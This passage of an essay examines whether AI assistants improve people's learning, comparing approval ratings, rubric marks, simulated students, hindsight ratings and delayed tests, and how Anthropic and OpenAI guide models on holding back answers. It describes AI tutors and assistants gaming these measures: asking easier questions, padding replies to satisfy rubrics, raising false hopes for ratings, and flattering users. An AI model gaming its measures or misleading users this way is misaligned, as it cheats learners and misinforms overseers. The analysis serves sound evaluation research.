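None of these studies connects a person's approval or usage to a later change in what that person can do. Sharma and colleagues have approval ratings but no record of the same user over time. Cheng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but it ended after one session. The Polish and Norwegian studies measured doctors' unaided performance before and after, but they did not randomly assign any doctors to work without AI or measure whether the doctors liked it.

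Sharma and colleagues cite two longer randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, on the psychological effects of sustained use. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, but that isn't evidence of dependence, and we can't infer from well-being whether users' skills changed.

A study could settle this by randomly giving people different assistants, or none, for several months. It would test what they can do alone at the start and end, and record their ratings and visits. If the people who rated an assistant highest or used it most lost the most ability, relative to similar people without it, the figures would be rewarding dependence. Retesting everyone after a few weeks without an assistant would show whether the loss lasts, which might also explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

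## Measuring and training for learning directly

A developer could score an assistant on what people can do after using it, rather than on their ratings. A proper test of learning is slow, though, so researchers have mostly trained and judged AI tutors on quicker substitutes. A system can raise its score on each of these substitutes without teaching anyone.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant and wants to know which one teaches fractions better. A sound test would have five features:

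1. Random assignment: chance decides who gets which version, because people who choose the version that gives hints may be more motivated to begin with.
2. An unaided test: everyone answers the questions alone.
3. A delay: the test comes at least a week later, since people often do well straight after reading a solution and then forget it.
4. New problems: some use the same method with different numbers, and others, like the water tank, leave people to work out which method applies.
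5. Unseen questions: nobody has trained the assistant on the test questions. Otherwise it could drill people on those questions and raise their scores without improving their grasp of fractions.

Few studies of AI tutors come close to this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) sorted 88 studies of tutoring systems by the strongest claim about learners each could support.

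| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| How well one component or response works | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching, as people or models judge it | 49 |
| What happened next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Learning gains in real people | 9 |
| Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 |

Only ten of the 88 studies measured learning in real people. Many of the others weren't meant to, because they had a narrower goal, such as building a simulated student. But even among the 62 studies of systems with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured learning.

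Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality aren't enough to show that a particular tutor does. They cite Ruffle&Riley, a system that engaged students more than reading did but didn't produce significantly more learning in the short term. They also cite a five-month high school trial by Chung and others, which shows that learning can be measured directly in ordinary schools. Students whose next practice problem was chosen by software did better on an unaided final exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order.

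### What the test would cost

Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their study of step-by-step plans, or about $13 for each of the 300 pairs. The money covered both the comparisons and the attempts, although some users took course credit instead. By comparison, Lambert estimated that a human preference label cost a dollar or more.

The $13 paid only for measuring how well people performed with assistance. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to bring everyone back for a second session without a plan, which would roughly double the payments. At the doubled rate, labelling one pair of responses for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost nearly $900,000.

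A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to wait a week for each label. Many labels would also be wrong, because chance often determines which plan does better over only a few attempts.

Testing whole versions of an assistant is more practical than testing single responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

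people per group = 16 / d².

For a small difference of 0.2, that means 400 people per group. If each of the 800 people earned $3.40 for a session with the assistant, as in the second fractions experiment, and the same again for a test a week later, the payments would come to about $5,400, plus the cost of replacing people who didn't return. A company could easily run such a trial before each release, but not after each of the many small updates in a training run, so it would need the substitutes during training.

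### Adding learning to ratings

One option is to keep ratings and add evidence of learning. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, researchers combined three kinds of feedback from their flashcard app: students' choices between mnemonics, their ratings, and the number of turns they needed to get a word right. Students' opinions had barely matched how quickly they learned, so the researchers needed a way to reconcile the conflicting evidence.

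They assumed that each mnemonic has a hidden effectiveness, θ, between 0 and 1, which influences all three kinds of feedback. For learning, the chance that a student gets the word right on any given turn is

p = σ(α × θ + β),

where σ is the function that turns reward gaps into preferences, and the model estimates α and β from the data. A student then needs 1/p turns on average, so a mnemonic with p = 0.5 takes two turns and one with p = 0.8 takes 1.25. Similar formulas connect θ to choices and ratings. The model estimates θ from all the feedback together, and the mnemonic with the higher θ in each pair becomes the one that training favours.

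The published formula allows α to be negative, which could happen when opinions and learning disagree. Slower learning would then count in a mnemonic's favour. The later plan study avoided this problem by requiring the corresponding numbers to be positive.

The combined signal gave the researchers more data to train on. Choices alone identified a preferred mnemonic in 348 pairs. The combined model also identified one in 117 tied pairs and in 12 pairs for which nobody had made a choice. GPT-4, as judge, preferred mnemonics from the model trained on the larger set 28% of the time and those from the choices-only model 18% of the time, with the rest tied. Two mnemonic experts rated the final system about as good as GPT-4 and worse than a professional writer.

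However, the researchers used GPT-4 because it agreed well with students' choices, which were a poor guide to learning. The project shows how to train on a mixed signal, but the researchers didn't test whether students learned words faster with the new system, so we don't know whether it teaches better.

A system could also game this measure of learning. The app asked for the definition in the same session and accepted any answer that shared enough words with the correct one. A mnemonic that restated the definition in a catchy way might help someone pass a turn or two sooner without helping them remember anything a week later.

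The researchers kept ratings partly because a bizarre or offensive mnemonic might still help people remember a word. Ratings can reveal such problems, which a vocabulary test would miss.

The earlier toy model suggests that a little learning data could help a lot. In that model, a response's rating is Q + G and the learning it produces is Q − c × G, where Q is quality and G is answer-giving. If a developer gives learning a weight of w and ratings a weight of 1 − w, the combined score is

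score = Q + (1 − w × (1 + c)) × G.

Selecting for this score increases learning whenever c × (1 − w × (1 + c)) is less than 1. At c = 1.5, selecting for ratings alone reduced learning, but selecting for this score would increase it if w is above about 0.13. A weight w of about 0.17 is enough for any value of c.

These figures assume that quality and answer-giving have equal variance. If the variance of answer-giving were four times as large, the weight needed at c = 1.5 would rise to 0.33. Random errors in the measure of learning would slow the improvement without reversing it, but the improvement could reverse if a system can game the measure.

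### Predicting the student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a prediction instead of waiting for a test. Their data consisted of conversations about maths problems that a student had got wrong. For each turn, they collected one reply from a human tutor and three from language models, and scored every reply with the formula

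score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r.

Here y is the chance that the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly, as estimated by a model trained to predict students' answers. GPT-4o graded the reply's teaching quality, r, using a rubric that covered whether the reply was accurate, helped the student progress, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student.

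Scarlatos and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so both parts counted equally. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the higher-scoring reply whenever two scores differed by more than 0.1.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.4 |
| Trained model | 65% | 9.4 |

The trained model achieved this mainly by using easier questions. In one problem, a woman buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen, and the student had mistaken her income for her profit. GPT-4o calculated the profit on half a dozen and followed with a question about the total profit. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 59%. The trained model suggested finding the cost of half a dozen first, with the question "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance was 84%.

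Both replies got 10 out of 10 for teaching quality. By the formula, they would score about 0.80 and 0.92, so the easier question alone would make the second reply the preferred one.

A correct next answer is a form of assisted performance, and a tutor could keep making correct answers more likely by asking smaller and smaller questions. A student can halve 50, for example, without learning the difference between income and profit. Breaking a problem into smaller steps can still be good teaching. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, most of the trained model's questions required more than simple arithmetic, and GPT-4o's reply gave away half the solution.

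A tutor could also lead the student straight to the answer. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and others, using simulated students, in which rewarding tutors for immediate success made them give away more solutions.

Scarlatos and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to play the students in their study's conversations, and they call the lack of real students its most significant limitation. The predictor was fairly accurate on those conversations. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it rated the correct one as more likely 76% of the time. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they favoured the trained model's replies, but their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

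### Marking the teaching

Rubrics like the one GPT-4o used for marking reward a reply for looking like good teaching. A system could earn most of the marks by naming an error, adding a hint and telling the student to keep going, even if the student understood none of it. In the comparison above, GPT-4o wrote its replies with the criteria in its prompt and then marked them itself. When the two university students used the same rubric, they gave the trained model the higher marks, and Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own writing.

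In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor on 210 maths problems. The annotators didn't know which was which. On average, they rated the AI tutor higher for engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding, although the difference in engagement wasn't statistically significant.

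The people who judged the conversations often disagreed with one another. Three language models that judged the same conversations favoured the AI tutor much more heavily than the people did, and their scores correlated little with the people's.

To save time, the annotators saw only the first five turns of each conversation. They tended to call the AI tutor more concise, although its full conversations were longer in 135 cases and shorter in only 68. A system trained on judgements like these could start well but waste the student's time later. An AI model also simulated the students on both sides of the comparison, so the annotators had no evidence of real learning.

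Benchmarks turn such rubrics into standard tests. According to Adak and colleagues, results from one benchmark, MathTutorBench, show that skill at solving problems doesn't reliably come with skill at teaching. In a 2025 competition to mark AI tutors automatically, the marks were still imperfect.

A rubric is still useful for rejecting tutor replies that contain false statements or give away the answer, but it is much less useful for choosing among replies that all look good.

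### Practising on simulated students

A developer can give the same simulated student two different explanations and compare the results. This is impossible with a real person, who can't unlearn the first explanation before hearing the second. Simulated students also cost little and can work through thousands of lessons.

For this to work, a simulated student has to respond to teaching as a real one would. Language models can already add fractions, so one playing a confused beginner may get the next problem right after almost any hint because it has dropped the role. Adak and colleagues list five common problems with simulated students, including this fake confusion, leaked knowledge or answers, unrealistic learning, and circularity between the simulator and the model that judges the tutor.

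All of these problems make the tutor look better than it is. In comparisons, simulated learners have differed from real ones in how they talk, what mistakes they make and how they learn. A tutor trained on one simulator could therefore learn prompts that make that simulator "improve" but don't help a person learn.

Even students' opinions are hard to simulate. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could predict ratings from 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students had answered biology questions and rated AI-written feedback on six criteria, such as clarity.

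Without examples of a student's other ratings, most models' predictions for individual students correlated at only about 0.1 with the real ratings. With six examples from the same student, the best correlation was 0.479. The models did better at predicting average ratings for different types of feedback, where GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.638 with no information about the students.

Adding personality traits had inconsistent effects on those averages, raising one Gemini model's correlation from 0.434 to 0.706 and cutting another's from 0.532 to 0.098. The models also tended to overrate detailed feedback full of symbols, so a developer who relied on their ratings might build an assistant that writes feedback students dislike.

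This experiment tested simulated ratings, not simulated learning, and a model could be bad at one and good at the other. Still, the result is a reason to check any simulated student against real ones before training on it. Because a simulator can sound like a teenager without learning like one, the most important check is whether it responds to changes in teaching as real students do.

### Rating after the consequences are known

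People might give more accurate ratings if they waited to see how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, mainly with shopping assistants. In their set-up, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the specifications and has to ask the assistant. If the customer rates the conversation before finding out what they bought, the assistant can earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

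Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the purchase and reveal whether the product met the customer's needs. Another simulated step then produced the rating. The assistant's claims could still affect what the customer bought, but not the product's features.

The researchers recruited 200 people to test the trained assistants. Each person's outcome scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 would score 0.8.

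| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one assistant left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters. However, both the training and the test used simple choices, and people in the test picked from a fixed set of questions and got prewritten answers.

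A student could similarly rate an assistant after the exam, but judging an explanation is harder than seeing that a television isn't 8K. A student who fails can't see how they would have done with a different explanation, and one who passes may credit the assistant for their own hard work.

Simulating the outcome is also harder. Liang and colleagues had a table of product features, but no table lists what a person will remember next week. A simulator would have to predict that, which has the same problems as simulating students.

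Hindsight ratings can also be gamed if people see only part of the outcome. Someone who learns that their television is 8K may be satisfied without knowing that a cheaper one would have met their needs. A student who rates an assistant after a short quiz may not know that the assistant skipped the rest of the course.

### What AI companies measure

At least one AI company has started to measure learning itself. OpenAI ran a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, according to Tech Defused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Some students used one of two variants of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides people step by step instead of giving quick answers. The rest used ordinary online resources without AI.

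Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics but showed no gain over traditional methods in neuroscience, according to Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*.

OpenAI argues that test scores alone don't show how AI affects learning over time. Its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* introduces a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. A randomised trial to validate the suite is under way. OpenAI plans to eventually release it to schools and universities, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026).

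The writer at Durham is suspicious of a company that invents a measure to show that its product works. That objection will matter for results from the new suite, but it doesn't undermine the microeconomics result, which seems to come from an ordinary exam. OpenAI makes the product, ran the trial and helped design the measure. The partners it names for further research belong to its Learning Lab, so their work wouldn't be a fully independent check.

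Releasing the suite would let outsiders test it, but developers could then train on it. An outside body could prevent this by keeping some questions secret.

AI companies sometimes publish research with unfavorable findings about AI. Anthropic's Tamkin co-wrote the programming trial in which people with an assistant did worse on the quiz. But outside researchers still need to be able to repeat such trials with the same models.

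Timing is a problem for companies too. OpenAI expects some of its research questions to take years to answer, according to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, and by then students will be using different models. It plans to combine long studies with shorter ones that give earlier results. Researchers won't know whether the early results predict lasting learning until some of the long studies finish.

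OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train study mode's behaviour into the main models after "iteration and student feedback". If that feedback consists mostly of students' opinions, OpenAI could end up training the models to teach in ways students approve of, whether or not they learn more.

### How hard each measure is to fake

Any measure, including a delayed test, becomes a target once developers train on it, but some measures are much easier to fake than others.

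| Measure | A cheap way to raise it without teaching | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on reading the response | Give the answer, or agree with the user | Ratings from people who have checked the answer |
| Rubric mark | Add a hint and some encouragement | Markers who see the whole conversation and what the student did next |
| Correct next answer | Ask an easier question | Questions of fixed difficulty |
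| Simulated student's progress | Exploit the simulator's quirks | Regular comparison with real students |
| Hindsight rating | Improve only the outcomes people will see | Showing people more of the outcome |
| Delayed, unaided test on new problems | Drill the topics most likely to come up | A broad set of secret questions that changes each time |

An assistant can get an undeserved good rating with one flattering sentence, but to raise the score on a delayed test, it has to change what a person can do a week later without help. Drilling does this to some extent, since someone who has practised adding fractions can usually add them. The wider the range of new problems on the test, the less drilling raises the score and the more the assistant has to teach.

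Delayed tests have weaknesses too. If one version of an assistant frustrates the weakest students so much that they don't return for the test, that version's average score goes up. Researchers can reduce this problem by following up with everyone they assigned to each version and reporting how many people each group lost. A fractions test also can't show whether an assistant made people less willing to attempt other hard problems.

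Developers could train on measures that are quick to collect, such as rubric marks, and use delayed tests to check them. If versions of the assistant with higher rubric marks also produce better test results, the rubric is probably still useful. If higher marks no longer come with better test results, the developers need a new rubric.

Developers who use test results to choose which version to release also optimise slightly for the test. By the best-of-n formula, picking the best of four versions applies about 0.6 nats of optimisation, compared with about 2.5 for picking the best of 32 responses. A test that developers use only for such choices should remain informative much longer than one they train on directly.

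## Who decides when an assistant should hold back the answer

Suppose a company runs a sound test and clearly finds that people prefer the full answer, but that those who get a hint do better on their own a week later. The company still has to decide what its assistant should do, because no test can determine how much of someone's time a little extra skill is worth.

### One request, three people

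Three people send an assistant the same request for a Python script that combines two mailing lists and removes the duplicates. One is a student with a programming exam on Friday. Another is a professional developer who has written dozens of such scripts and has to deliver this one by five o'clock. The third is someone at a small charity who has never programmed and will have to repair the script whenever the lists change.

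The simplest policy is to follow the request, so all three get the script. According to the earlier argument for ratings, people know what they came for and can ask for a lesson if they want one. The policy is also predictable, and the company doesn't have to decide what is good for strangers. It suits the professional, but the student gets no practice, and the novice gets a script they may not know how to fix when it breaks.

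The assistant could instead give each person the response they would approve of if they thought it over with the relevant facts. The student would probably choose hints, the professional the script, and the novice the script with an explanation of the parts most likely to need changing. This policy respects people's aims while allowing for their mistakes about how to achieve them. But the three people send identical messages, so the assistant can't tell from the message alone which response each would choose.

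A teacher, parent or employer could decide instead. A teacher knows about the exam and can see a whole term of work rather than one conversation, and a parent may know that a child gives up too easily. An employer pays for the professional's time and is responsible for the result. But they also have their own interests. If the charity expects the novice to leave in six months, it may not want to pay for the hours the novice would need to learn Python.

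Finally, the assistant could teach by default and hand over the script only when someone insists. Liu and colleagues argue that good collaborators know when not to help. They describe a mentor who realises that a student who keeps returning with coding problems is learning only to rely on help. Someone who gets an unwanted hint can also ask again, while a skipped lesson may go unnoticed until the exam. However, the mentor and student have agreed to teach and to learn, and the professional has made no such agreement with an assistant.

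| Policy | Student | Professional | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | A script and no practice | A script in good time | A script they can't repair |
| Follow reflective endorsement | Hints | A script | A script with an explanation |
| Follow a teacher, employer or parent | Hints, if the teacher controls the assistant | A script | Whatever the charity will pay for |
| Teach by default | Hints | A delay | A lesson, which may be too hard |

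A rough calculation helps to compare the policies when the assistant can't tell the three apart. Let s be the share of people sending this message who would, by their own standards, be better off with a hint. Let b be what such a person loses by getting the script, and a what anyone else loses by getting a hint. The average losses are

always give the script: s × b

always give a hint: (1 − s) × a

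so hints are the better default when s is greater than a / (a + b). If a skipped lesson is three times as bad as an unwanted hint, the threshold is 25%. Suppose s is 20%. The script then costs people 0.6 on average and the hint 0.8, in units of one unwanted hint. A quick question about what the person needs would beat both if it cost everyone 0.1 and they answered it accurately.

Researchers could estimate s with surveys and follow-up tests. The ratio of b to a is harder to estimate because it compares an ability with an inconvenience, and the student and the professional would probably set it differently.

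### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants. According to this document, Claude should help people by considering what they are asking for, the goal behind it and the standards they haven't mentioned. It should also respect their right to make their own decisions and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. The document distinguishes this kind of helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

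Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable when it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic makes an exception if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. So the professional should get the script, as should a student who never mentions the exam, but a student who mentions it should get some teaching. The novice is a borderline case, since "I'll have to look after this" doesn't quite express a wish to learn programming.

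Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to for the value they get rather than out of compulsion. But it also tells Claude not to assume too much about what someone "really" wants, to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and to remember that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build products on Claude, have more say than users. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Operators can also stop users from changing certain behaviours. A school with its own homework helper could therefore tell Claude to give only hints and prevent students from switching that off, while a parent whose child uses somebody else's product has no comparable power.

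OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says a model should consider how the user might respond if shown an overlooked consequence or given a chance to think, and raise the point when appropriate. For example, it might help someone reconsider an angry email. But it shouldn't act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as though the user had already made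 it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. Anthropic lets Claude's guess about this help determine which kinds of reliance Claude supports, while OpenAI treats such a guess mainly as a reason to raise the matter with the user. If a student has mentioned an exam, a model that follows OpenAI's text could ask whether they would rather try the script themselves, and should write it if they say no.

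In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial.

The October revision may also conflict with the aim of supporting agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because it thinks responses should suit each user, and it treats users' comments and context as the evidence of what suits them. If a student's comments show that they love complete solutions, a model that adapts to those comments will tend to provide complete solutions.

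### Whether the models comply

OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March, OpenAI said such gaps can arise because training may lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. It added that a model can give the right response in training for the wrong reason, then behave differently in a new situation.

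OpenAI released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, alongside that explanation. They cover as many statements in the document as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI believes the results show real, broad improvement from older models to newer ones, although it attributes a small part of the difference to judging old models by recent rules. The results predate the October revision, and OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. A few examples per rule also can't show how often ChatGPT writes a script for someone who needed the practice.

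Anthropic has published evaluations of how Claude treats users' wellbeing. They focus mainly on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm, so a model could do well on them even if it did students' homework whenever they asked.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), an outside benchmark, addresses the question more directly by scoring assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. The researchers found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant can support a person's agency in one respect and undermine it in another.

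Language models simulated the users in this benchmark and graded the replies, so the benchmark has the same weaknesses as other automatic scores for teaching. It can measure whether an assistant encourages someone to try writing the script, but not whether that person could write one a week later. The models it tested are also more than a year old.

### Modes that people can switch on

The three largest assistant makers all offer a setting for people who want to be taught. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. It asks questions, gives hints and checks what the student has understood before moving on. Google's Guided Learning, in its Gemini assistant, breaks a problem into steps and can add diagrams and quizzes. Anthropic introduced a Learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other users. A similar setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, leaves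 parts of the program for the user to write.

These modes avoid most of the argument about who decides, because the learner does. They are also easy to leave, so a student who chooses hints can still get the full answer later. When OpenAI launched study mode, students could turn it off mid-conversation, and neither parents nor schools could lock it on.

The evidence of benefit is limited. OpenAI's own trial found higher exam scores in only one of two subjects. The trial also assigned students to study mode, so it can't show how many would have turned the mode on themselves or kept it on when a problem became difficult. In the fractions experiment, people given the assistant were free to choose how to use it, and most used it mainly for answers. But they were paid participants with no exam to pass, and students who want a good grade might choose differently.

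Opt-in modes are least useful to people like the novice, who thinks of the script as a chore rather than a lesson and has no reason to look for a study setting.

People could get more from these modes if they could commit themselves in advance. OpenAI's new text covers a similar case, in which someone has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask them once to confirm, and place the order if they do. If the same person orders cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask.

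thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with a rule that at least takes considerable effort to undo. The objection is stronger for studying than for cake. The student's instruction on Monday was made with a clear head and for the very situation that arises on Thursday, and a single confirmation is hardly an obstacle. But the student may also have learned something since Monday, such as that the exam won't cover scripts. A delay of ten minutes, which the student sets and can change the next day, would protect the earlier decision without making it permanent.

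### "Eat your veggies"

Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor judges of which plans help them. They still warn against ignoring preferences, because optimising only for what helps people risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect.

One objection to holding back answers is that it is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to decide what they spend their time learning, and an assistant usually knows so little about them that its guesses will often be both wrong and intrusive. A teacher who misjudges a pupil affects only that pupil, but a company's view of what people ought to learn reaches everyone who uses its product. OpenAI makes a related point that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. In its example, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco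 company should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. A professional would have a similar complaint if an assistant made them explain a loop before giving them a script.

There is also the practical objection that people can go elsewhere. A student who closes an assistant that gives hints and opens one that gives answers has learned nothing from the first.

Holding back is easier to defend when the right answer depends on feelings and facts that only the user has, because asking about them is part of a good answer. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would stop giving direct answers to questions such as "Should I break up?" and would instead help people weigh their options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time…*. But an assistant asked to remove duplicates from a mailing list already has everything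 it needs, so it would be holding back only for the user's development.

Balepur and colleagues respond to the charge by saying that developers can "cook/season" the vegetables to the user's liking. Learning and enjoyment can go together, since the medical students in Texas and the physics students with an AI tutor both learned more from methods they also liked. For the student with the exam, an assistant could supply a script that runs but lacks the step that finds duplicates, which would be less discouraging than starting from a blank page. Balepur and colleagues also suggest asking experts, such as teachers, to judge what helps people learn. Experts could improve the hints, but they have no special authority to decide whether a professional should get a hint.

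The assistant could also ask the user, "Will you need to write something like this yourself?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and distinguishes the student from the professional. It works less well for the novice, who may not know how often mailing lists change format. Asking every time would soon become irritating, so the assistant should remember the answer and say when it is using it. Infobae reports an example of this from OpenAI's document, in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model can use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Similarly, an assistant could tell the student that it has left the last step unfinished because of Friday's exam, and that they can have the rest if they want it.

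An assistant that offers both the hint and the script should show the hint first and put the script one click away. The students in the Harvard physics classes learned more when they tried a problem before seeing the solution, and a student can't make a first attempt if the full script is already on the screen. This order lets the student choose when to see the script, though a tired student may still click immediately.

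The assistant can also tell users that people who copy solutions tend to do worse soon afterwards when they work alone. Users may not know this, and they can still take the script after hearing it. Mentioning it once is useful to someone with an exam, but adding it to every answer would be the kind of moralising that, as Anthropic tells Claude, people find disrespectful.

All of these replies depend on the assistant being open about holding back. An assistant that silently gave a weaker answer and let the student believe it was the best available would deceive them and take away their choice. The paternalism charge is strong against that, and against a hint that nobody can refuse. It is much weaker against a question or a visible default that the person can quickly overrule. For the mailing-list request, a reasonable policy would be to write the script unless something in the conversation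 suggests that the person will have to manage alone, and in that case to ask. Hints that people can't refuse belong in products that a school has set up for teaching, or in limits that people have set for themselves.

### Whose reflection, and when

Even under that policy, the assistant has to guess what people would endorse, often from a single message, and it will sometimes mistake a student for a professional. Longer memory would help, but only if people agree to let the assistant keep a record of their exams, jobs and weaknesses.

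The idea of reflective endorsement also doesn't settle which moment of reflection should guide the assistant. On Thursday night, the student may think carefully and decide that sleep matters more than practice. On Friday, seeing the exam paper, they may regret it. Ten years later, in a job that involves no programming, they may be glad they slept. Each judgement could be sincere and well informed.

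The assistant can also influence the judgement. Suppose the novice gets a finished script every week for a year and then says, after some thought, that this suits them. They may be right, but they might also endorse it because they now find it hard to imagine doing the work themselves. People can't be expected to notice every such influence, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called a flattering assistant objective about as often as a critical one. An assistant that constantly praised self-reliance might also produce users who were grateful for its hints, including some who would have been better off with the script.

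Asking for approval later doesn't solve this. Hindsight ratings worked in the shopping experiments partly because the assistant couldn't change the television's features. When the benefit is a change in the person, the assistant may also have changed the standards that person uses to judge the change. A developer who trained on that approval would again reward whatever produces it.

Developers could reduce the problem by asking people, before they start using an assistant, what they want to be able to do. The novice might say they want to be able to repair the script alone by the summer. In the summer, the developer could test them, show them the result and only then ask whether they had received the right kind of help. Developers could also randomly assign people to an assistant that teaches or one that hands over scripts. If both groups endorsed the assistant they were given, their endorsement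 would be poor evidence about which one had served them better.
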